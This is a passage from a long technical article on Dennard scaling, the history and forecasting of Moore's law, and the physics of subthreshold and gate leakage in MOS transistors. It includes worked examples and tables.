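Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, compared a conventional transistor that had a 5-micrometre channel and a 100-nanometre insulator with a version five times smaller in every dimension. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller device, the two devices' curves nearly coincided. Its threshold voltage was also five times lower. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely and electrons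 moved about 10 percent less easily in the smaller device's more heavily doped silicon.

Dennard had presented the first results at a conference in December 1972, where the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre insulator. Many engineers then thought 100 nanometres was near the practical minimum.

The table gives the rules and the effect of one generation at k = 1.4, the typical factor according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012).

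| Quantity | Multiply by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel length and width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Supply and threshold voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Concentration of impurities | k | 1.4 |
| Electric field | 1 | 1 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Circuits per unit area | k² | 2.0 |
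| Power density | 1 | 1 |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. Because the electric field is unchanged, electrons are as dense under the gate and move as fast as before, but the channel is narrower by a factor of k, so the current falls by k. The gate's smaller area divides its capacitance by k² and the thinner insulator multiplies it by k, so the capacitance also falls by k. Delay is CV/I, the time the current needs to move a charge of CV, and power is voltage times current.

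Suppose a chip has a million circuits, runs at 100 megahertz on 3.3 volts and uses 20 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same area holds about 2 million circuits and runs at 140 megahertz on 2.4 volts. Each switching event takes 36 percent as much energy as before, but there are twice as many circuits and they switch 1.4 times as often. Since 2 × 1.4 × 0.36 is about 1, the new chip also uses 20 watts, even though it performs 2.8 times as many switching events per second.

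Wires benefit less from scaling than transistors do. A scaled wire is k times shorter, but its cross-section is k² times smaller, so its resistance rises by a factor of k. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so the delay along the wire stays the same while transistors speed up. Critchlow describes how manufacturers compensated by keeping wires thicker than the rules prescribe, adding more wiring layers and, in the late 1990s, introducing copper.

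### If the voltage stays the same

The result depends on lowering the voltage. Dynamic power density is the number of circuits per unit area times C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of each circuit, V is the voltage and f is the frequency. If dimensions shrink by a factor of k and the voltage stays fixed, the number of circuits per unit area rises by k² and the capacitance of each falls by k, so power density is multiplied by k times the factor by which the frequency changes.

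If the frequency rises by a factor of k, power density rises by k². But the same voltage across a shorter channel also produces a stronger field, which can drive electrons k times faster over a distance k times shorter. The frequency could then rise by k² and power density by k³, the figure in the National Academies' *Computers of the Future*. Real transistors fall short of this because electrons in silicon approach a maximum speed as the field increases. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) therefore uses a frequency gain of k for constant voltage.

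| Rise in power density | One generation (k = 1.4) | Four generations (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls by k, frequency rises by k | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed voltage, frequency rises by k | 2 | 16 |
| Fixed voltage, frequency rises by k² | 2.7 | 64 |

### Fifteen years at 5 volts

For about the first 15 years, the industry shrank its transistors but kept the voltage the same. Early MOS chips ran on 10 to 20 volts. Manufacturers moved to 5 volts in the early 1970s because customers wanted MOS chips that worked alongside TTL, the standard 5-volt family of logic chips, not because of Dennard's rules. Critchlow notes that many transistors of the 1970s could have taken a higher voltage and would have been faster with it. At first, manufacturers could therefore shrink transistors at 5 volts without damaging them.

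Heat became a problem for chips in the 1980s. The dominant circuits, called nMOS, used only one type of transistor and drew steady current in one of their two states. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report that large chips went from using one watt to several, and that the last nMOS ones used more than 10. Switching to CMOS cut a processor's power roughly tenfold because its peak currents, though as large as before, lasted only about a twentieth of a clock cycle. This saving let manufacturers keep the supply voltage at 5 volts for several more years.

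Some engineers had been proposing 3.3 volts since the mid-1980s. Sales staff and system designers resisted because the industry had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, and chips on different voltages were awkward to connect. Another reason to stay at 5 volts, according to Critchlow, was that chips from the same factory varied less in speed. At a given speed, a transistor designed for a higher voltage has a longer channel, so a printing error of a given size changes its length by a smaller percentage.

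Strong fields also accelerated some electrons enough to damage the transistor, which at first kept channels in 5-volt transistors from shrinking below about 1 to 1.5 micrometres. Engineers then doped the edge of the drain more lightly to weaken the field there, which let these channels shrink to about 0.6 micrometres.

### The voltage cuts of the 1990s

By about 1990, heat and reliability problems had made 5 volts impractical for fast processors, and makers of portable equipment also wanted lower power. Leading chips went to 3.3 volts, then 2.5, then 1.8. Accounts of when the 5-volt period ended range from the 0.8-micrometre to the 0.5-micrometre generation, probably because companies switched at different times.

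They also disagree on how closely voltage then followed dimensions. Horowitz and colleagues start from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres and find that voltage fell in proportion to size down to 0.13 micrometres, at about 10 volts per micrometre, as constant-field scaling requires. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, put the change to 3.3 volts at 0.6 micrometres and find that voltage then fell only roughly as the square root of feature size down to 0.13. Much of the disagreement comes from the starting voltage. Both falls end at about 1.3 volts, and a fall from 3.3 volts is too small to match the shrinkage.

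The square-root rule fits the longer history better. According to Critchlow, Dennard's group designed its first 1-micrometre transistor for about 4 volts. For a channel of 0.15 micrometres, strict scaling would reduce that to 0.6 volts, and the square-root rule would reduce it to about 1.5. The chips of the late 1990s used 1.8 volts. That is three times the voltage under strict scaling, so charging a given capacitance took nine times the energy.

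In the 1990s, chip designers followed what Dennard and colleagues called generalized scaling. They shrank transistor dimensions by one factor and voltage by a smaller one, and let the electric field rise. Manufacturers accepted the extra heat in return for speed. The higher voltage also gave circuits more margin against electrical noise and small differences between transistors.

### Why chips still became hotter

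Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, tested the rules on Intel's processors, and the results agreed with the theory. When Intel moved an existing design to the next process at the same voltage, the chip used about the same power on roughly half the area. Power fell when Intel reduced the voltage along with the dimensions.

With each generation of new designs, Intel doubled the clock frequency, where scaling alone would have raised it by 43 percent, and made chips about 25 percent larger. Designers got the extra frequency by using faster circuits and dividing the work into shorter steps, with fewer logic gates in each. Doubling the frequency raises power density by about 40 percent per generation, even with perfect voltage scaling. Borkar found that chips of the 0.6-micrometre generation had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate's heating coil. He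 calculated that if the trends continued, a processor would use about 2,000 watts in 2010, even if the voltage kept falling by 30 percent a generation.

Danowitz and colleagues compared Intel's 80386 of 1985 with a Pentium 4 from the early 2000s. Feature size had fallen 16-fold and voltage about fourfold, while frequency had risen 200-fold. Those changes alone would have raised power density 200-fold (16 × 200 / 4²). Strict scaling would have cut voltage and raised frequency by a factor of 16 each, leaving power density unchanged. The smaller voltage cut accounts for a factor of 16 in the difference, and the faster clock for a factor of 12.5. Actual power density rose only about 32-fold, because designers also learned to save power, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

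The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the number of transistors could not have kept growing for decades without these rules, because chips would eventually have melted. That is plausible over several decades but too strong for any single decade, since component counts kept doubling during the 15 years when chips stayed at 5 volts. Chips had started out cool enough to absorb some extra heat, and CMOS then removed most of it. But switching to CMOS could save power only once, while the voltage could in principle fall with every generation.

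### The voltage that does not shrink

The voltage could not fall indefinitely, because the thermal voltage, kT/q, does not depend on the transistor's size. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, not the scaling factor, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is the typical thermal energy of an electron expressed as a voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature.

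A transistor that is off holds electrons back with an energy barrier, but a few always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Lowering the threshold voltage lowers the barrier. In a conventional transistor at room temperature, each tenfold reduction in off-state current requires at least 60 millivolts of threshold voltage, whatever the device's size. A threshold of 0.4 volts, about what the 1974 rules gave for a 1-micrometre channel, allows at most six or seven such reductions. Another fivefold shrink would lower the threshold to 0.08 volts, leaving the off-state current only about 20 times smaller than the current at threshold.

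Dennard and colleagues wrote that their scaling rules fail below the threshold voltage, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* incorrectly states that the original paper ignored leakage. They considered lowering the chip's temperature by the same factor k, which would shrink the thermal voltage too. For their fivefold reduction, the chip would have had to run at about 60 kelvin, or −213°C. But electrons move much more easily through cold silicon, so the rule for current would no longer have held. For chips at room temperature, they concluded, designers had to accept that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were most concerned about DRAM, where leakage drains the stored charge.

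The criticism is fair when applied to the paper's rule for power, which has no leakage term. A reader who took only the list of scaling factors would have missed the paper's warning. Leaving out leakage made little difference while threshold voltages were high.

Leakage influenced the choice of voltage well before it used much power. In 2006, Dennard and his co-authors believed that the square-root trend was a compromise in which voltages fell slowly enough to keep speed rising and leakage under control. In 1999, Borkar assumed that thresholds would fall by only 15 percent per generation, half of what strict scaling required, and still expected the off-state current per micrometre of transistor width to rise fivefold each generation. That is a 125-fold increase over the three generations from 0.25 to 0.1 micrometres.

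## The forecast as an industry timetable, and tests of its accuracy

Carver Mead, who had calculated the smallest workable transistor with Hoeneisen, also gave Moore's forecast its name. Mead taught at the California Institute of Technology and was a friend of Moore's. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought the name to a wider public in the late 1970s. In 1977 Noyce wrote about chips in two widely read science magazines and reprinted Moore's 1975 graph.

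Noyce changed the graph's label, which made the trend look more general than it was. Moore had plotted only chips that were nearly as complex as factories could make. He had no points between 1965 and 1968 because he could find hardly any products from those years that qualified. Noyce's label mentioned only circuit complexity and the year of introduction, so readers could think the line described chips in general. Ordinary chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line.

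### Where the 18 months came from

The best-known version of the law is a doubling every 18 months, which Moore never forecast. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he attributed it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that if complexity doubled every two years and transistors also became faster, computer performance would double every 18 months.

In effect, House allowed about 12 percent a year for faster transistors. Component counts that double exactly every two years fall short of the 18-month figure by a factor of three per decade.

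### From forecast to timetable

Moore did not think that anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. A few years later, competition between memory makers made it costly to depart from the usual pace. Most American companies developing the 64-kilobit DRAM tried techniques they would need for the 256-kilobit generation, and ran into delays. Their Japanese competitors improved proven 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of making a memory chip falls quickly as production grows, so latecomers faced high costs while having to match prices that early sellers had already cut. By 1983, Japanese companies controlled three quarters of the world DRAM market.

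A company could therefore lose its market by moving too slowly or by attempting too large a step. By the mid-1980s, people in the industry equated their usual pace with Moore's law.

In the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, based a technology roadmap on the pace Moore had forecast. The version Moore showed in his 1995 speech ran to 2010 and set line widths for coming generations of chips. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose last edition appeared in 2016, succeeded it. The engineering society IEEE now publishes a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

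Roadmaps helped because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and measuring instruments. Different suppliers spend years developing these, and a supplier who finishes early has nobody to sell to. A shared date let all of them start in time. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, chip companies used Moore's law to plan their research and development cycles.

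### Target or falling costs

Many writers have concluded that the forecast fulfilled itself. Moore preferred another explanation: "Moore's law is really about economics." The Chip Letter describes a cycle in which better chips enlarge the market, and the extra sales pay for the research and factories that produce the next chips. The fall in cost was large enough to create new markets. In 1995, Moore pointed out that a 4-megabit memory with over four million transistors sold for less than one Fairchild transistor had in 1960. He estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold.

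The forecast's use as an industry target cannot explain the first 15 years of growth, because component counts were doubling regularly before companies planned around it. It also does not explain the rate between 1975 and 1995, when the number of components on memory chips doubled about every 1.7 years, as the trends in chip area and line width implied, rather than every two years.

Products without a famous forecast have also improved at steady percentage rates. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and beer, followed trends of roughly similar shape, though information technologies improved faster than the others.

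Having a written target also did not keep progress on schedule once transistors became difficult to shrink. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) see signs that Intel's transistors have shrunk more slowly since about 2000 than the international roadmap called for.

Falling costs are therefore a better explanation than the timetable for why the growth happened. The timetable probably made the growth more regular, since falling costs alone would not ensure that dozens of suppliers were ready for the same generation in the same year.

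### Predictions of an end

Engineers have repeatedly expected transistors to stop shrinking within a few years. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law was always ten years away.

| Who and when | Expected limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1971 | Channels of about 0.4 micrometres | Companies made channels shorter than 0.15 micrometres by the late 1990s |
| Engineers around 1980 | Printing with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, at lines of about 1 micrometre | Factories still print with light |
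| Moore, 1995 | Conventional optics would go no further than 0.18 micrometres | Machines with lenses printed several finer generations |
| Researchers on gate insulators, 2000 | Silicon dioxide could be no thinner than about 1.3 nanometres | The limit held, and manufacturers changed the material |
| Various researchers, in the 2010s | Growth based on silicon would fail around 2020 | Chips still gain transistors, but density grows more slowly |

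Moore explained his doubts in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law*. Finer lines require light of a shorter wavelength, and almost every material absorbs light at the wavelengths needed below 0.2 micrometres. The image also stays sharp over a smaller depth, so the wafer has to be flatter. Each layer must line up more precisely with the one below, or the finer lines increase density only slightly. Moore called everything beyond 0.18 micrometres "terra incognita". He admitted that he and some other engineers had expected the same trouble at one micrometre, but he thought this time the properties of materials would force a change of direction.

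Deep-ultraviolet lasers let the industry make features smaller than 0.18 micrometres while still using lenses. According to Burg and Ausubel, Intel has used these lasers for all its processors since 1998. Absorption eventually forced the change Moore expected. The newest machines use extreme-ultraviolet light and focus it with mirrors, because lenses would absorb it. Factories began using these machines in volume about two decades after the 0.18-micrometre generation.

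Most of these forecasters correctly identified a problem in the technology of the day, but wrongly assumed that engineers would keep the same material, light source or transistor design. That record is a reason to doubt the next announced end date, but it does not show that engineers can get around every limit. Moore was right in 1975 that the gains from tighter packing were about to run out, and nobody has found a way to lower the thermal voltage of a chip at room temperature.

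By September 2022, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had declared Moore's law dead, while Intel's head, Pat Gelsinger, was calling it alive and well.

### A law with several definitions

The law has been hard to refute partly because people kept changing what it measured. By 1975, Moore had switched from measuring the chips with the lowest cost per component to measuring the most complex ones. In the early 1980s, engineers treated the law as a rule about DRAM, and later they applied it to the transistor counts and speeds of processors. Each change suited the leading products of the time, and people still counted the old successes in the law's favor.

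The measures gave different rates. Across 43 DRAM chips from five generations, sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. The number of components on the most complex memory chip doubled about every 20 months over nearly the same period. Both figures could be described as "about two years", but over two decades the faster rate produces about seven times as much growth. A fair test therefore requires choosing the quantity and the rate before looking at the data.

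Burg and Ausubel measured transistor density, using the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold in each year from 1959 to 2013. They fitted two periods of constant percentage growth to the data, with the break in the early 1970s.

| Quantity | Doubling time, first period | Doubling time, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 14 months | 25 months |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 17 months | 33 months |

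The two rows differ because chip area also grew, doubling every 8.3 years. In the second period, density contributed 0.36 doublings a year and area 0.12, for a total of 0.48 doublings a year in transistor count. By this measure, Moore's two rates fit the transistor count well, but about a quarter of the growth in the second period came from larger chips.

The errors in the fit to density came in long runs above or below the line, and every chip since 1999 was denser than the line predicted. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off. They compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Constant growth in two periods scored −26, two S-curves −40 and six S-curves −46. In the six-curve model, density rose at least tenfold in about six years during each wave, then hardly changed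 for three years or more. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to advances such as MOS transistors and deep-ultraviolet printing.

The evidence that Intel's progress paused at times is stronger than the evidence that it came in exactly six waves. Six S-curves have 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. The search also targeted steep rises followed by several flat years, so it was likely to find some.

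Burg and Ausubel then fitted a larger S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves, a step they call speculative. The curve levelled off after one or two more waves. An S-curve's formula always includes a ceiling, so fitting one to six points cannot show that density has a ceiling.

### Forecasting costs from time or from experience

Hindcasting tests a formula by fitting it only to data up to some past year, then comparing its forecast with what happened next. This is stricter than checking the fit to old data, because a formula can fit old data well and still predict badly. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a small example by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast's error range, though four years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

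Nagy and colleagues hindcast the 62 technologies in their database, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared several formulas for inflation-adjusted cost per unit. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles.

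Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's was close behind because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost is proportional to e^(−mt) and cumulative production to e^(gt), then cost is also proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Both laws then fit the data equally well.

Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law differ when production growth changes. Suppose the cumulative output of a chip doubles every year and its cost halves every two years, so that cost halves with each fourfold rise in cumulative output. If cumulative output then doubles only every two years, Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve every two years, while Wright's predicts that it will halve every four. The database had too few such cases to show which law is right. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017),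 forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Unlike the passage of time, production depends on customers, so a forecaster who relies on dates is assuming that demand will keep growing as it did before.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is approximately

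K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average rate. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from a small error in the estimated average rate, whose effect grows every year. With five past changes, the second term is larger than the first for forecasts more than five years ahead.

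Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, estimating each rate from just five yearly changes. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this persistence and chose its value to match the observed errors. The corrected formula fitted well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years.

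Their transistor data cover 38 years, in which the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39 percent a year. The table applies the corrected formula to that record.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Range with about a two-in-three chance | Typical error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 6 to 26 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 47 to 470 | 2.3 |
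| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3,600 to 135,000 | 3.6 |

After 20 years, the cost of a transistor could easily be six times higher or lower than the forecast. But transistors became cheaper so quickly that a sixfold drop normally took only about three and a half years. Extrapolation can therefore be fairly good at predicting when a technology will reach a given cost but poor at predicting its cost in a given year.

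The real uncertainty is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, which a forecaster at the start could not have known. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they left out. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had long enough records to test this.

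The formula also cannot be used to predict a change in the underlying rate. Someone who projected annual doubling from 1975 to 1995 would have overestimated the number of components by a factor of about 250. Moore avoided most of that error by considering each source of growth separately.

### What each doubling costs

Moore also worried about rising manufacturing costs. When Intel started in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. In 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years, a thousandfold rise in about three decades. The new machines processed about as many wafers per hour as the old ones, but the wafers had 16 times the area, so equipment for a given area of silicon had become about 60 times as expensive. Factories then under construction cost more than $2 billion, and Moore expected work on a $3 billion factory to begin by 1998. Under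 Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, factory costs double about every four years.

Sales could not keep pace with such costs forever. Moore extrapolated the chip industry's growth and found that its sales would rise from 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 to 1 percent in about 2005, 10 percent in about 2025, and 100 percent by the middle of the century. Since that was absurd, growth had to slow, and he thought finance would increasingly set the rate of technical progress.

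The price of equipment did not stay on its trend either. The Chip Letter reports that ASML shipped its newest printing machine to Intel in 2023 for about $275 million. If prices had kept rising at their 1968 to 1997 rate, it would have cost roughly $6 billion.

Research spending rose steeply too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) added up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with university degrees to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

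The size of the increase depends on which companies' research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the increase was eightfold. For Intel and its competitor AMD alone it was 352-fold, but that mostly reflects the growth of the two companies, since Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

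Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to describing this as ideas becoming harder to find, because a doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as one in the early 1970s and so unsurprisingly takes more people. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds that the two sides largely agree about the data and disagree about whether to measure progress in percentages or absolute amounts. Clancy also reports Kressel's objection that transistor density is too narrow a measure, because much chip research aims at other improvements, such as lower energy use.

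Percentages are the right measure for a forecast of doublings, whatever the decline is called. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If that pattern continued but effort stayed at its 2014 level, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last, and the next five would take about 15 years instead of ten.

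## How a switched-off transistor leaks

In 2002 Andrew Grove, then Intel's chairman, spoke at the International Electron Devices Meeting, where Moore had revised his forecast in 1975. Kim and colleagues report in *Leakage Current* that Grove singled out the current through switched-off transistors as a limit on how much more circuitry a processor could hold. Designers in the 1980s could ignore this current because their transistors had high threshold voltages, and CMOS chips lost almost no power except when they switched.

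### Leakage's share of chip power

Intel's data sheets for the Pentium III processor give an early measurement of leakage. They list the power the chip draws at full load and in a "deep sleep" state, in which nothing switches and all the power is leakage. Butts and Sohi (2000), in *A Static Power Model for Architects*, compared two versions made with Intel's 180-nanometre process. The 1-gigahertz version drew 33.0 watts at full load and 3.74 watts in deep sleep, so leakage was 11 percent of full-load power. The 1.13-gigahertz version drew 41.4 and 5.40 watts, which put leakage at 13 percent. Leakage was 44 percent higher in the second version, although its clock was only 13 percent faster.

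Leakage's share of power was higher in everyday use, because dynamic power drops when a processor has little to do, while leakage hardly changes. Taur estimated that around 1 percent of a processor's transistors switch at any instant and the rest only leak.

Butts and Sohi expected leakage to reach half of all chip power within three generations. In 2003, Kim and colleagues judged that it was already approaching dynamic power. In 2004, The Register's *Intel to cut Prescott leakage by 75% at 65nm* reported that the 90-nanometre Pentium 4 used more power than the 130-nanometre version, although smaller transistors should use less. An executive at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC then described a customer's design that lost half its power to leakage, according to Design & Reuse's *Leaky chips test designers skills*.

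| Chips | Leakage's share of power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, 2000 | 11 and 13% | Data sheets for two Pentium III versions |
| Chips of 2003 | Approaching half | Estimate by Kim and colleagues, based on the industry roadmap |
| 90 nm | Up to 50% | Forecast reported by Design & Reuse |
| Below 65 nm | More than half | Projection by Kim and colleagues |
| 65 nm | Up to 80% | Forecast reported by Design & Reuse |

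The data sheets are much better evidence than the forecasts, which extended a steep trend. The 80 percent figure in particular made little allowance for manufacturers changing their transistors in response, and Intel was already promising to cut leakage to a quarter in its 65-nanometre process.

### Electrons with enough energy to cross

Most of the leakage in these chips was subthreshold leakage, which flows from source to drain while the gate voltage is below the threshold. It occurs because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier between the source and the drain.

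The share of electrons with at least an energy E above the typical level is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Raising the barrier by kT ln 10 therefore cuts the current tenfold. Dividing this energy by the electron's charge q gives a voltage, (kT/q) ln 10. At room temperature, the thermal voltage kT/q is 26 millivolts and ln 10 is about 2.3, which gives the minimum of 60 millivolts stated earlier.

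A change in gate voltage does not reach the barrier in full. The gate insulator and the depletion region beneath it act like two capacitors in series, so they divide the voltage between them. Moving the barrier by 1 millivolt takes n millivolts on the gate, where n = 1 + C_d/C_ox. Here C_d is the capacitance of the depletion region and C_ox that of the insulator. The gate voltage needed for a tenfold change in current, called the subthreshold swing, is then

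S = n × (kT/q) × ln 10

An off transistor has a gate voltage of zero, which is a full threshold voltage V_T below the point where it starts to conduct strongly. Its leakage is therefore

I_off = I_0 × 10^(−V_T/S)

where I_0 is the current at the threshold.

Suppose a chip has two billion transistors. In ordinary CMOS logic, about half of them are off at any moment. If each of those billion transistors leaks 10 nanoamperes at a supply of 1 volt, together they leak 10 amperes and waste 10 watts. If engineers lower the threshold by 100 millivolts and S is 85 millivolts, the leakage rises by a factor of 10^(100/85), or about 15, and the chip wastes about 150 watts even when idle.

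Kim and colleagues give typical thresholds of 0.45 volts for 180-nanometre processes and 0.35 volts for 130-nanometre ones, a fall of 100 millivolts in one generation. Older 5-volt chips had thresholds of around 0.7 volts. At the same S, a transistor with a 0.7-volt threshold leaks about 13,000 times less than one with a 0.35-volt threshold. The older chips also had far fewer transistors.

According to Kim and colleagues' figures, raising the threshold by 100 millivolts cuts leakage about tenfold but makes a transistor switch about 15 percent more slowly. Designers therefore began to use low-threshold transistors only on the paths that set the chip's speed, and high-threshold ones elsewhere.

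Taur used the leakage formula to find the lowest practical threshold voltage, allowing each switched-off transistor an average leakage of a few tens of nanoamperes, or a few amperes in all on a chip with 100 million transistors. At the worst-case temperature of 100°C, this requires a threshold of at least about 0.2 volts. Fast circuits need a supply voltage several times the threshold, so Taur expected the supply voltage to stop falling too, at about 1 volt.

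### Why better manufacturing cannot lower the minimum

The formula for S has two variables, temperature and n. Manufacturing affects only n, which cannot fall below 1 because at n = 1 the barrier already follows the gate voltage completely. The minimum S at room temperature is therefore about 60 millivolts.

Good transistors are very close to this limit. In *Field-Effect Transistors based on 2-D Materials*, Luisier, Klinkert and colleagues (2023) simulated a transistor whose gate covers three sides of a thin silicon fin. With a gate 50 nanometres long, S was 60.8 millivolts, so a perfect gate would have lowered S by about 1 percent.

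Replacing the silicon does not help either. *Correlated Electron Materials and Field Effect Transistors for Logic* (2012) explains that the minimum is the same for any channel material and any gate insulator, as long as the transistor works by raising and lowering a barrier. Ghosh (2018) shows why in *Transmission engineering as a route to subthermal switching*, using an ideal channel that lets through every electron above a certain energy and none below it. Even then, the current would change only as sharply as the number of electrons changes with energy. That number depends on the temperature of the source, which the gate does not control.

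There are two remaining ways to lower S. One is to cool the transistor, because S is proportional to absolute temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum is about 15 millivolts. Kim and colleagues thought refrigeration was promising against subthreshold leakage but saw serious technical and cost problems. Cooling also doesn't reduce leakage through the gate insulator. The other way is to use a switch that works on a different principle, such as the tunnel transistor, which filters out the most energetic electrons.

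### When the drain lowers the barrier

In a short transistor, the drain's voltage lowers the barrier, which only the gate controls in a long one. *Sub-threshold Leakage Modeling and Reduction Techniques* (Kao, Narendra and Chandrakasan, 2002) illustrates this effect, called drain-induced barrier lowering. *Analog and digital circuit design in 65 nm CMOS* (Gielen, Dehaene and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a fall in the threshold voltage that grows with the voltage on the drain. If the drain lowers the threshold by 100 millivolts, the transistor in the earlier example leaks 15 times as much. Punch-through, one of the two effects behind Hoeneisen and Mead's smallest transistor, is the extreme case of drain-induced barrier lowering.

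The lowering of the barrier depends on the ratio of the channel length L to a "scale length" λ, which is roughly the depth of the depletion region plus three times the thickness of a silicon dioxide insulator. Taur gives the lowering as proportional to e^(−πL/2λ). This factor is 0.009 when L is 3λ and 0.095 when L is 1.5λ, so halving the channel length from 3λ increases the lowering about tenfold. Taur puts the shortest useful channel at 1.5 to 2 times λ.

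A shorter channel therefore needs a smaller λ, which means a shallower depletion region and a thinner insulator. Taur's rule of thumb was that the insulator's thickness should be 1/25 to 1/20 of the channel's length, so a 30-nanometre channel needs an oxide 1.2 to 1.5 nanometres thick.

Short channels also make S larger, because the gate has less influence on the barrier. When Luisier and colleagues shortened the gate in their simulation from 50 to 15 nanometres and kept the fin 10 nanometres wide, S rose from 60.8 to 160 millivolts. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, leakage would be about 86,000 times smaller than the current at threshold in the longer transistor, but only 75 times smaller in the shorter one. Narrowing the fin to 1 nanometre brought S back to about 60 millivolts, but such a thin fin would be extremely hard to manufacture reliably.

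### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

The gate insulator stops electrons because they do not have enough energy to enter it. But in quantum mechanics, an electron also behaves as a wave that fades inside the insulator instead of ending at its surface. If the insulator is thin enough, part of the wave reaches the far side, so some electrons pass through. Physicists call this tunnelling.

The fraction that passes is roughly e^(−2κd), where d is the thickness of the barrier and κ increases with its height. For silicon dioxide, the current grows about tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres removed, which is less than one layer of atoms. Thinning the oxide from 3 nanometres to 1.2 raises the current about a billionfold. The industry had reached 1.2 nanometres, or about five atomic layers, by 2005. The keynote talk *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* lists a 35-nanometre gate and a 1.2-nanometre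 oxide for 65-nanometre transistors of the time.

Taur put the most gate leakage a chip could tolerate at 10 amperes per square centimetre. If the gates that are switched on cover a tenth of a square centimetre in total, this adds up to 1 ampere, or about 1 watt at 1 volt. The limit sets a minimum oxide thickness of 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres. The estimate of 1.3 nanometres from 2000, mentioned earlier, is near the middle of this range. In 2002, De's *Leakage-Tolerant Design Techniques for High Performance Processors* gave gate leakage of 10 to 100 amperes per square centimetre for oxides approaching 1 nanometre, which is at or above Taur's limit.

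Gate leakage occurs mainly while a transistor is on, because the gate voltage then attracts electrons, which tunnel into the gate. Subthreshold leakage occurs while the transistor is off, when electrons cross from source to drain. A transistor with a thin oxide and a low threshold therefore wastes power in both states.

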